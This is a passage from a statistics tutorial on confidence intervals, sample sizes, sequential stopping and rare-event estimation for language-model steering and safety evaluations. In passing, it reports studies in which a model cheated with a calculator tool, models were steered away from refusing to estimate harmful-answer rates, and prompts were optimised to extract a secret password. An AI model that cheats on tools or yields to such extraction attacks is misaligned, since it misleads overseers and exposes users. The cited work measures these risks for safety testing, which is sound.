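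**The bootstrap** does badly on yes-or-no data. It draws n outcomes with replacement from the n observed ones, recalculates the rate, repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. With nine yeses in 50 trials, each redraw is a binomial experiment with a rate of 18%, so the redraws only approximate a distribution that the binomial formula gives directly. The interval is about 8% to 30%. With no yeses, every redraw also has none, and the interval collapses to zero, as the Wald interval does.

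Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, measured how often Wald and bootstrap intervals contain a true rate of 95%. With ten trials, the Wald interval did so 40% of the time and the bootstrap interval 38%, because about 60% of such experiments produce ten successes, which shrinks both intervals to the single point 100%. By symmetry, coverage is equally poor at a true rate of 5%. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling raised the bootstrap's coverage to 95%. This fix is useful for measures with no simple interval formula, such as the F1 score for classifiers. For a single rate, Wilson's formula works without resampling, and Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 trials.

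Anglin prefers Agresti–Coull as the default because it is simple. Kahouadji also favours it, based on simulations for every number of trials up to 1,000 and every rate from 1% to 99%. Coverage was at least 95% in 62% of these combinations for Wald, 80% for Wilson and 84% for Agresti–Coull. For up to 100 trials, the shares were 14%, 61% and 75%. These figures understate how well all the methods perform, because a combination with 94.9% coverage counts as a failure. Each estimate also comes from 1,000 simulated samples, so a method with exactly 95% coverage would fail about half the time by chance. Agresti–Coull's slightly longer intervals also give it an advantage on this criterion.

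### When the normal approximation is good enough

Miller recommends using the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors for evaluations and considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues, writing partly in reply, accept that this normal approximation works with thousands of questions but object to using it with the tens or hundreds that many specialised tests now have. They give no number of trials above which it becomes safe, because that number depends on the true rate, which nobody knows in advance.

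The two positions are closer than the title *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* suggests. One of Miller's invented examples is a score of 83.6% on 164 programming questions, and there the Wald and Wilson intervals differ by less than a point at each end. On the 5,000-question mathematics test they differ by about a hundredth of a point. The difference is larger at low rates:

| Observed rate | Method | 50 trials | 200 trials | 1,000 trials |
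|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Wald | 36.1% to 63.9% | 43.1% to 56.9% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 50% | Wilson | 36.6% to 63.4% | 43.1% to 56.9% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 18% | Wald | 7.4% to 28.6% | 12.7% to 23.3% | 15.6% to 20.4% |
| 18% | Wilson | 9.8% to 30.8% | 13.3% to 23.9% | 15.7% to 20.5% |
| 2% | Wald | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.1% to 3.9% | 1.1% to 2.9% |
| 2% | Wilson | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.8% to 5.0% | 1.3% to 3.1% |

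The number of trials alone does not settle the matter. At 2%, the two methods still disagree visibly with 200 trials, while at 50% they already agree to the first decimal place. What counts is how often the rarer outcome occurred. The distance between the two centres, as a share of the half-width, is roughly

z × |½ − p̂| / √( np̂(1 − p̂) )

For low rates this is close to 1/√k, or about a third of the half-width with ten successes and a tenth with 100. The choice makes little practical difference once the experiment has produced at least about 100 yeses and 100 noes. That takes 200 trials at a rate of 50%, about 560 at 18% and 5,000 at 2%, and few steering experiments with a low rate include that many.

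For a single yes-or-no rate, Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger argument, since Wilson's formula takes no extra work and is no worse in large samples. The normal approximation, however, extends easily to continuous scores and, with some changes, to clustered trials and differences between conditions.

### Whether guaranteed coverage is worth the width

Every method except Clopper–Pearson falls below 95% coverage at some true rates. For rates from 1% to 99% and 250 trials, Thulin found worst-case coverage of about 88% for Jeffreys, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti–Coull. With 2,000 trials, the worst case for Jeffreys and for Wilson was still not above 94%. Clopper–Pearson's coverage never drops below 95% if the trials are independent, so *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) describes it as often regarded as the "gold standard".

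Thulin showed that the Clopper–Pearson interval is longer than the Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull intervals by about 1/n on average, almost regardless of the true rate and the confidence level. The difference is about 2 percentage points with 50 trials and 0.1 points with 1,000. The Clopper–Pearson method requires about 2/d more trials than the Jeffreys method to get an interval of total length d. For an interval 5 percentage points long, that means about 40 more trials, whether the rate is 5% or 50%.

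Critics of the exact interval say that a confidence level should describe average coverage, and that the worst coverage usually occurs at rates near 0 or 1 that may not matter in practice. Defenders reply that claiming too much certainty is worse than claiming too little. They add that the binomial model, unlike most models, can be exactly right, so there is less reason to approximate. Thulin presents both sides and notes that some regulators require exact intervals.

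The coverage guarantee often fails in steering studies because trials that share a prompt or a concept are not independent. Making the interval two percentage points longer does not correct for treating 50 related trials as independent. The guarantee is useful when each trial uses a new prompt and a decision depends on the interval not overstating what the data show, such as when a developer claims that a harmful behaviour occurs in at most a stated share of cases.

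Clopper–Pearson's coverage guarantee is also useful when a claim rests on one end of the interval. A 95% interval should miss on each side about 2.5% of the time, but with 50 trials and a true rate of 4%, all of Wilson's misses are intervals that lie entirely above 4%. Someone who used only the lower end to claim that the rate was at least that high would be wrong 4.9% of the time with Wilson and 1.4% of the time with Clopper–Pearson. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice when the guarantee is needed, because Thulin found that widening an approximate interval until its worst-case coverage reaches 95% generally makes it longer than the Clopper–Pearson interval.

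### A rule for choosing, with code

- Use the Wilson interval by default for a single rate with independent trials, or the Jeffreys interval if a Bayesian reading is wanted.
- Use Clopper–Pearson when the claim is "at least" or "at most", or when a guaranteed 95% matters more than a point or two of length.
- Use Agresti–Coull for calculations by hand, preferably with more than 40 trials. Brown and colleagues recommend it for larger samples and prefer Wilson or Jeffreys for small ones.
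- Keep the Wald interval for quick estimates when both outcomes have occurred at least 100 times.

Publishing k and n beside the interval lets a reader who prefers another method recompute it. In Python, the SciPy library covers the main cases:

```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta

k, n = 9, 50
result = binomtest(k, n)

# Wilson: 0.098 to 0.308
print(result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="wilson"))

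# Clopper-Pearson: 0.086 to 0.314
print(result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="exact"))

# Jeffreys: 0.093 to 0.303 (if k = 0, set the lower end to 0;
# if k = n, set the upper end to 1)
print(beta.ppf([0.025, 0.975], k + 0.5, n - k + 0.5))
```

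## Choosing the number of trials for a stated precision

An experimenter who knows how precise a rate has to be can run the interval formula backwards to find the number of trials. The Wald half-width is z√(p(1 − p)/n). Setting it equal to a target d, squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = z²p(1 − p) / d²

rounded up to a whole number. Here p is the rate the experimenter expects, because planning comes before the data. For an expected rate of 20% and a half-width of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 trials. The Wald interval is a poor way to report a small experiment, but it is usually good enough for this job. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* notes that the statistician Robert Newcombe advised against using it for anything else.

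| Expected rate | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 73 | 203 | 1,825 |
| 20% | 62 | 246 | 683 | 6,147 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 | 9,604 |

The required number of trials is largest at a rate of 50% because p(1 − p), the variance of a single trial, peaks there. If p differs from one half by e, the variance is ¼ − e², so small departures from 50% barely reduce the number of trials. A rate of 30% or 70% still needs 84% as many. Someone with no idea of the rate can plan for 50%, using the approximation n = 1/d², which is easy to remember and slightly overestimates the number needed. It gives 400 trials for ±5 points and 10,000 for ±1 point.

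Each number in the table is the number of trials needed to estimate one rate. A study that reports rates at five steering strengths needs the full number of trials at each strength, and more if the trials share prompts.

### Rates near 0% or 100%

The 19 trials in the top left corner of the table are too few to rely on. At a true rate of 5%, 38% of such experiments would produce no yeses, and their Wald intervals would shrink to a single point at zero. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* describes a worse case, a true rate of 1% with a target of 4 points either way. The formula gives 24 trials, but the resulting Wald intervals contain the true rate only 21% of the time, because the other 79% of experiments produce no yeses.

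A safer method is to compute the Wilson interval at the expected count, k = np, and raise n until it is narrow enough. A few lines of Python do the search:

```python
from math import sqrt

def trials_needed(p, d, z=1.96):
    n = 1
    while z * sqrt(n*p*(1-p) + z**2/4) / (n + z**2) > d:
        n += 1
    return n

print(trials_needed(0.05, 0.05))   # 83
print(trials_needed(0.01, 0.04))   # 57
```

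For a rate of 5%, the Wilson method requires 25, 83, 215 and 1,838 trials for margins of ±10, ±5, ±3 and ±1 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 19, 73, 203 and 1,825 under the simple formula. For rates of 20% and 50%, it requires one to four fewer trials than the simple formula. The two methods differ by less than 10% when the expected counts are at least 25 yeses and 25 noes.

Half-widths can mislead at low rates even when the arithmetic is right. With 83 trials and an observed rate of 5%, the Wilson interval runs from 2% to 12%, so it reaches 7 points above the estimate and only 3 below. Thulin warns against reading half the length of such an interval as an error tolerance for this reason. If the upper end u is what matters, the experimenter can plan for it directly. Solving Wilson's condition for n, with u as the candidate rate and p as the observed one, gives

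n = z²u(1 − u) / (u − p)²

An interval that ends at 10% around an observed 5% takes 139 trials.

Another problem is that the number of yes answers will rarely equal its expected value. If the true rate is 20%, 245 trials give a Wilson half-width of 5 points when exactly 20% of the answers are yes. In nearly half of all experiments, more than 20% are yes and the half-width is slightly larger. The code in *Calculation of sample size guaranteeing the required width* (2018) therefore uses a high count instead of the expected one to choose the number of trials. Planning for a count that 90% of experiments will not exceed takes about 270 trials.

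For the Clopper–Pearson interval, Thulin derived a formula in terms of the total length L:

n = [ 2z²p(1 − p) + 2z√( z²p²(1 − p)² + Lp(1 − p) ) + L ] / L²

At 20% and a total length of 10 points it gives 266.

### Planning from a pilot

All these formulas require a guess at the rate, and a small pilot run is a natural way to get one. Suppose 4 of 20 pilot trials give a yes. Planning for a rate of 20% gives 246 trials for a half-width of 5 percentage points. But the Wilson interval for 4 of 20 runs from about 8% to 42%, and the required number of trials ranges from 114 at the lower end to 374 at the upper end. If the true rate is 42%, 246 trials will leave the interval wider than planned.

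It is best to plan at the value in the pilot's interval closest to 50%, which is 42% here and requires 374 trials. If the interval contains 50%, as it does after 8 yeses in 20, the number is 385. Some of these trials will be unnecessary if the rate turns out lower than planned. Thulin calls planning at 50% needlessly conservative more often than not, and offers a compromise that averages the expected interval length over a prior distribution of rates. With a uniform prior, his method gives 257 trials for a Clopper–Pearson interval 10 points long, compared with 404 at a rate of 50%. The average is a fair target for someone who runs many evaluations, but it doesn't guarantee the interval's length in any one of them.

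A pilot of 20 reduces the planned number of trials only from 385 to 374. A pilot of 100 with 20 yeses gives an interval of 13% to 29% and reduces the number to 316. Small pilots are more useful for finding broken prompts and grading errors than for saving trials. Their outputs can count towards the final total if nothing about the experiment changes afterwards and the experimenter did not use them to choose the layer or steering strength.

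### Absolute and relative precision

A half-width of 5 points is an absolute precision. It is reasonable for a rate of 40% and nearly useless for a rate of 1%, where the interesting question is whether the outcome happens once in 50 trials or once in 500. Relative precision states the error as a fraction r of the rate itself. Substituting d = rp into the planning formula gives

n = z²(1 − p) / (p r²)

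For an error of plus or minus half the rate (r = 0.5):

| Expected rate | Half-width | Trials | Expected yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 points | 16 | 8 |
| 20% | 10 points | 62 | 12 |
| 5% | 2.5 points | 292 | 15 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 1,522 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 15,351 | 15 |

A rate of 50% needs the most trials for a given absolute precision, but for a given relative precision the number of trials keeps rising as the rate falls. Multiplying the formula by p gives the expected number of yeses (last column), z²(1 − p)/r², which is approximately z²/r² for low rates. The relative precision of a low rate therefore depends almost entirely on how many yeses the experiment collects. It takes about 15 to estimate the rate to within plus or minus half of its value, 96 for a fifth and 384 for a tenth.

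*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* recommends values of r between 0.1 and 0.5 for rates of 10% or less. An r of 0.5 gives only a rough estimate. For example, with 15 yeses in 1,522 trials, the Wilson interval is 0.6% to 1.6%.

Planning for a rate of 50% doesn't ensure enough trials to estimate a very low rate. It gives about 600 trials for a half-width of 4 percentage points, and if the true rate is 0.1%, more than half of such experiments will produce no yeses.

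### Adding trials until the result looks good

Everything so far assumes that the experimenter chooses n before seeing any results. In practice, people often run a batch, look at the results, and run more if they are unclear. Suppose a very large control run has shown that a model gives a certain answer 20% of the time without steering, and a new steering vector does not change that rate. A researcher runs 100 steered trials and checks whether the 95% interval excludes 20%. If it does, the researcher stops and reports an effect. If not, the researcher adds another 100 trials and checks again.

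One check has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. With two equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8%, with five it is 14%, and with ten it is 19%. The chance rises because the researcher keeps the first interval that excludes 20%, even though each interval has about the right coverage on its own. A researcher who kept adding trials and checking forever would be certain to find a false "effect" eventually, because the error measured in standard errors has no upper limit over an endless run, although its peaks grow extremely slowly.

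Fixing n in advance removes the problem without requiring more trials. The researcher can watch the data come in, as long as the results do not affect when the run ends.

An experimenter can also stop once the interval reaches a target width, wherever the interval lies. Nordin and Schultzberg (2024), in *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments*, prove that ordinary 95% intervals keep their coverage under this rule as the target width becomes small, and that the rule uses about as many trials as a fixed plan with the variance known. Their proof is for a difference between two averages and adapts a 1965 theorem about a single average. The rule is safe because the width depends little on whether the estimate is too high or too low. For example, an observed rate of 45% gives almost the same width as one of 50%. The experimenter can also estimate the total number of trials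 needed at any point by putting the current rate into n = z²p(1 − p)/d², which removes much of the need for a pilot.

The argument is weaker at low rates, where an estimate that is too low also makes the interval too narrow. If the true rate is 20%, the first two trials agree 68% of the time, which gives the Wald interval zero width and stops the experiment. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) calls it a "fundamental flaw" to assume that a fixed-n interval keeps its guarantee when its width determines when to stop. Using the Wilson width and setting a minimum number of trials avoids the worst failures, but the coverage is still approximate. Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei (2017), in *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials*, compute the stopping rule that needs the fewest trials on average for a given width, but its coverage is guaranteed only on average over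 a prior distribution of rates.

A researcher who wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear needs wider intervals. The simplest method is to plan five checks of the results and compute a 99% interval at each. The chance that any of the five intervals misses the true rate is then at most about 5%. Since z rises from 1.96 to 2.58, a 99% interval needs 1.73 times as many trials as a 95% interval of the same width.

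With an ordinary method, the interval at each n, considered separately, has a 95% chance of containing the true rate. With a confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that the intervals at every n, from the first trial onwards, all contain it. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the difference as whether "for all n" is outside the probability statement, as in an ordinary method, or inside it, as in a confidence sequence. An experimenter using a confidence sequence can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time, for any reason.

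One way to construct the interval is to imagine a gambler for each candidate rate. To test 20%, the gambler starts with one dollar and bets on yes at fair odds, so that each yes multiplies the money by 1.8 and each no by 0.8. If the true rate is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and in a fair game the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The experimenter therefore discards a candidate rate once its gambler has 20 dollars, and the remaining rates form the interval. If the true rate were 50%, this gambler would typically reach 20 dollars in about 16 trials. In practical versions, the gambler adjusts the size of the bets as results arrive and can bet on no as well as yes.

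Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, report that a confidence sequence can be less than twice as wide as the usual interval. For one standard sequence, the multiplier on the standard error is about 3.0 at the number of trials it is tuned for and 3.6 at a hundred times that number, compared with 1.96 for a fixed plan. The number of trials needed grows with the square of the multiplier, so reaching the same width takes about 2.3 times as many trials in the first case and 3.4 times as many in the second. These multipliers apply at rates near 50%. At a rate of 1%, this sequence is far too wide because it assumes the largest possible variance, but Howard and colleagues also give sequences that adapt to the observed variance.

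The choice of confidence sequence can matter more than the decision to use one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compares two kinds in interpretability experiments. In one experiment, Asiaee simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits, made matching changes to the internal activations of both networks, and checked whether their predictions agreed. One simplified network agreed with the original about 99% of the time. Showing that its rate was at least 90% took 64 trials with a betting sequence and 1,141 with a simpler sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance. For another simplified network, which agreed about 92% of the time, the betting sequence took 4,725 trials and the Hoeffding sequence had not finished after 10,000.

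For a half-width of 5 points at a rate of 50%, the options compare as follows:

| Rule | Trials |
|---|---|
| Fix n in advance | 385 |
| Stop when the interval is narrow enough | about 385 |
| Five planned looks with 99% intervals | 664 |
| Confidence sequence from Howard and colleagues, tuned to this size | about 900 |
| Simple Hoeffding sequence from Asiaee | 4,172 |

The table somewhat understates the value of confidence sequences, because they let many experiments stop long before reaching full precision. They are most useful when each trial is expensive and the goal is to tell whether a rate exceeds some threshold. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce the cost further by using other models' recorded answers to choose which question to ask next. For a typical steering study, where a few hundred more outputs cost little, fixing n is simpler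 and gives a narrower interval for the same money.

### What a given number of trials can tell apart

The precision needed depends on how the rate will be used. A team that will pursue a steering vector only if it works at least 10% of the time doesn't need to know whether the rate is 40% or 60%, so a small experiment is enough. The next table assumes a true rate of 20% and a fixed n. Its last two columns give the chance that the Wilson interval will lie entirely above 10% and entirely above 15%.

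| Trials | Interval if 20% are yes | Chance of ruling out 10% | Chance of ruling out 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7% to 51.0% | 32% | 12% |
| 50 | 11.2% to 33.0% | 56% | 19% |
| 100 | 13.3% to 28.9% | 87% | 35% |
| 400 | 16.4% to 24.2% | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 17.6% to 22.6% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Ten trials are enough to distinguish an outcome that nearly always happens from one that rarely does, but not for much else. Nine yeses in ten trials give an interval of 60% to 98%, and one yes in ten gives an interval of 2% to 40%.

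Lindsey's 20% detection rate comes from fifty trials, which are enough to show that the model sometimes detects injected concepts but usually fails. With fifty trials, an observed rate of 20% only just rules out a true rate of 10%. But 44% of experiments with a true rate of 20% would produce fewer than ten detections and fail to rule out 10%. A trial count chosen so that the expected interval only just excludes a threshold will therefore fail to exclude it about half the time.

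With 100 trials, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is at most 10 points, and a rate of 20% is usually distinguishable from 10% but not from 15%. With 400 trials, the half-width is at most 5 points, which is enough for most claims that a vector works "about a fifth" or "about half" of the time. With 1,000 trials, it is at most about 3 points, so a difference between 20% and a benchmark of 22% could still be due to chance.

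For rare outcomes, even 1,000 trials give only a rough estimate of the rate. Ten yeses in 1,000 are consistent with any true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

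## Rare outcomes and counts of zero

An experiment may not produce a rare outcome even once, and researchers then report a rate of 0%. The true rate could still be several per cent, depending on how many trials they ran.

### The upper bound and the rule of three

If the true rate is p, then n independent trials all come out no with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

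(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 trials, the bound is 3.0%. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such experiments would have produced at least one yes.

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule gives 30% for 10 trials, where the exact bound is 26%, and 10% for 30 trials, where the exact bound is 9.5%. With more trials, the difference hardly matters.

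This bound is one-sided, so the full 5% chance of error is the chance that the bound falls below the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, so 0.025 replaces 0.05 and the rule becomes 3.7/n. For 0 of 100, the two-sided bound is 3.6%, which is also the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval. The one-sided bound suits a researcher who planned to claim only that the rate is at most some value. Someone who would have reported a two-sided interval for any other count should do the same for zero. If a researcher switched to the one-sided bound only after seeing a zero, their intervals would exclude a true rate of 3% in about 6% of 100-trial experiments.

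### Rereading "0% false positives"

In concept-injection studies, the unsteered control trials often produce no reports of an injected thought. Lindsey counted 0 reports in 100 trials, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* gives 0 in 50 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0 in 30 for Qwen3-235B.

| Unsteered controls | One-sided bound | Two-sided bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
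| 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 0 of 30 | 9.5% | 11.6% |

Each of these controls has enough trials to rule out a false-positive rate as high as the detection rate of about 20%. If the false-positive rate were that high, all 30 answers in a 30-trial control would be "no" in only about one experiment in 800.

Weaker effects need more control trials. Detection rates in the Qwen and Llama experiments were above zero at every layer, but the lowest were 3.6% for Qwen and 4.3% for Llama. Both are below the upper bounds from the matching controls, so the controls alone cannot show that steering increased reports of injections at those layers. We would need 82 control trials without a yes to bring the one-sided bound under 3.6%.

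A false-positive rate of 3% can also matter a lot outside the experiment. Suppose someone used the model's reports as an alarm, with that false-positive rate and a detection rate of 20%. If half of 10,000 conversations contained an injection, there would be 1,000 correct alarms and 150 false ones. If only 100 of the 10,000 did, there would be 20 correct alarms and 297 false ones.

Unsteered controls, however many are run, also cannot show whether steering itself makes the model more likely to say yes. At one layer and strength, the steered Qwen model claimed to detect a feeling of having hands 29% of the time, and it answered yes in 16% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it reported injected thoughts in another model as often as in itself. The researchers therefore focused on layers where it reported them clearly more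 often in itself, and at those layers the detection rate exceeded all these false yes rates.

### Showing that a rate is below a threshold

To show that a rate is below a threshold u, the experimenter can solve the zero-count formula for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − u)

This gives 299 trials without a yes for a threshold of 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The plan needs relatively few trials, but it fails if even one produces a yes. If the true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% threshold, 299 trials will still produce at least one yes in 26% of experiments.

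A plan that allows one or two yeses needs more trials but fails less often when the rate really is low. With c yeses allowed, n has to be large enough that a rate of exactly u would produce c or fewer yeses at most 5% of the time:

```python
from scipy.stats import binom

def trials_to_show_below(u, allowed=0):
    n = allowed + 1
    while binom.cdf(allowed, n, u) > 0.05:
        n += 1
    return n

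print(trials_to_show_below(0.01))      # 299
print(trials_to_show_below(0.01, 1))   # 473
```

The last two columns give the chance of passing the 1% test at two true rates.

| Yeses allowed | Trials for under 1% | Trials for under 0.1% | Chance of passing if the rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 92% | 32% |
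| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 97% | 39% |

All three plans usually fail when the true rate is 0.5%, even though the claim would be correct. A threshold should therefore be well above the rate the experimenter expects.

Researchers have to decide how many yeses to allow before they start the trials. Suppose a researcher plans to allow none, gets one yes in 299 trials, and then extends the run to 473, passing the model if there are no more. A model with a rate of exactly 1% would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

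### Small rates at large scale

A bound of 0.1% may be low enough for a laboratory experiment but far too high for a product. If a model gives a million replies a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 bad ones. At a rate of one in a million, the model would give one bad reply a day on average, and the chance of at least one on a given day would be 63%.

Even if the outcome never occurs in testing, showing that its rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials. In general, a developer would have to run about 3N tests to show that a deployment of N replies should produce fewer than one failure on average, which means running more tests than there are replies in the deployment.

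Direct sampling can detect behaviours with fairly low rates if the developer has enough data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. They expected to detect new misbehaviours only at rates of about 0.003% or higher, the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 conversations. For one kind of cheating involving a calculator tool, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 but measured 35.2 after release. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not have fixed.

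### Importance sampling

For a rate of one in 100,000, direct sampling needs about ten million runs to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the rate, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Importance sampling avoids most of this cost by drawing outputs from an altered model that produces the outcome often. Each yes then counts for less than one, in proportion to how much the alteration raised its probability:

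estimate = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if output xᵢ shows the outcome and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model writes that output, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered model does. Suppose the original model produces the outcome once in 10,000 outputs and the altered model produces it 20% of the time. If the alteration made every such output exactly 2,000 times more likely, 500 samples from the altered model would include about 100 with the outcome. Each would have a weight of 1/2,000, and averaging over all 500 samples would give an estimate of about 0.01%. Sampling directly from the original model would take about 1.25 million trials to reach the same precision.

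Steering is one way to make the altered model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) steered five open models away from refusing and estimated how often the unsteered originals would answer 313 harmful requests. Most of these rates were too low for ordinary testing to reveal. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000.

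That saving is far below the 2,500-fold saving in the ideal example because the weights vary from output to output. Each weight is a product of ratios, one for each token. If the two models' probabilities differ by 10% in the same direction at each of 100 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of almost 14,000. Angell and colleagues limited this variation partly by switching back to the original model after the first few tokens, so that the ratios for the rest of the answer equal one.

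The method relies on the altered model producing every kind of yes that the original produces, often enough for each kind to appear in the sample. Suppose half of the original's yeses are of a kind that the altered model writes only once in 100,000 outputs. This kind will almost never appear in 500 samples, so the estimate will usually be half the true rate, with nothing in the data to show the error. In about one run in 200 it does appear, with a weight of 5, and the estimate jumps to about 1%, a hundred times too high. The estimates are correct only when averaged over many runs.

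This kind of error is hardest to detect at the lowest rates. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request and left out requests that never produced a yes in those samples. They also report a rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4, but 10,000 samples without a yes show only that the rate is below 0.03%. At rates this low, even occasional grading errors by the judge could outnumber real cases.

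Importance sampling can also search over prompts instead of outputs. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in arithmetic problems and found that a few values caused most of the errors. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Sampling such values more often reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156, but by a factor of only 3.7 in a case where the failures were more spread out. The method also needs some observed failures before it can learn which values to sample more often.

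Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They used small transformers with one to four layers and estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model and checked its estimates against rates measured on 4.3 billion random inputs. They compared importance sampling with a method that needs no example of the rare outcome. That method splits each recorded activation into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent, so n recorded activations yield n² artificial ones. Importance sampling did better, and both beat direct sampling.

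Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known reference rates, which nobody would have in a real application. Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared the methods without this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned zero, while the recombination method gave estimates that were too high. The recombination method was therefore the better choice under scoring rules that penalise underestimates heavily. The reference rates are also uncertain, since a rate of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to about four hits in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a standard error of 48% of the rate.

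The largest reported efficiency gain for very rare outputs comes from Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They make the altered model by training the original's weights towards the outcome, using a continuous signal in place of actual examples. For one family of events with rates from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the compute used for training. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates on larger models would have taken too much compute.

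Most of these methods need access to a model's internals or its output probabilities, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only its replies. It splits a rare event into steps, such as a reply being among the longest 10%, then among the longest 10% of those, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long replies. They used artificial prompts built from another model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use.

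### Extrapolating from the highest scores

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst of a million prompts will be after testing only a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the behaviour. This can be informative even if no test reply does. They convert each probability p into a score,

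ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose that, of 1,000 test prompts, the tenth highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Going from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. A straight line in ψ means that every further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by two thirds again, so the forecast for the highest probability is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000.

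In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, it was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. To save computation, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence in most of these tests, which leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

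The forecast can fail if the line bends beyond the test data, or if the test set lacks the kind of prompt that causes the worst replies. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one test set, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

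They also built a case in which the test set usually lacks the dangerous prompts. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts contains none of these attacks 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts contains at least one 94% of the time. When the test set contains no attacks, its highest scores come from milder prompts, and a line fitted to those scores cannot predict how the model will respond to the attacks. Testing more prompts helps only once the set is large enough to include the rare kind. If one prompt in a million is of that kind, a test set of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing one.

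## Dividing trials between prompts and repeated samples

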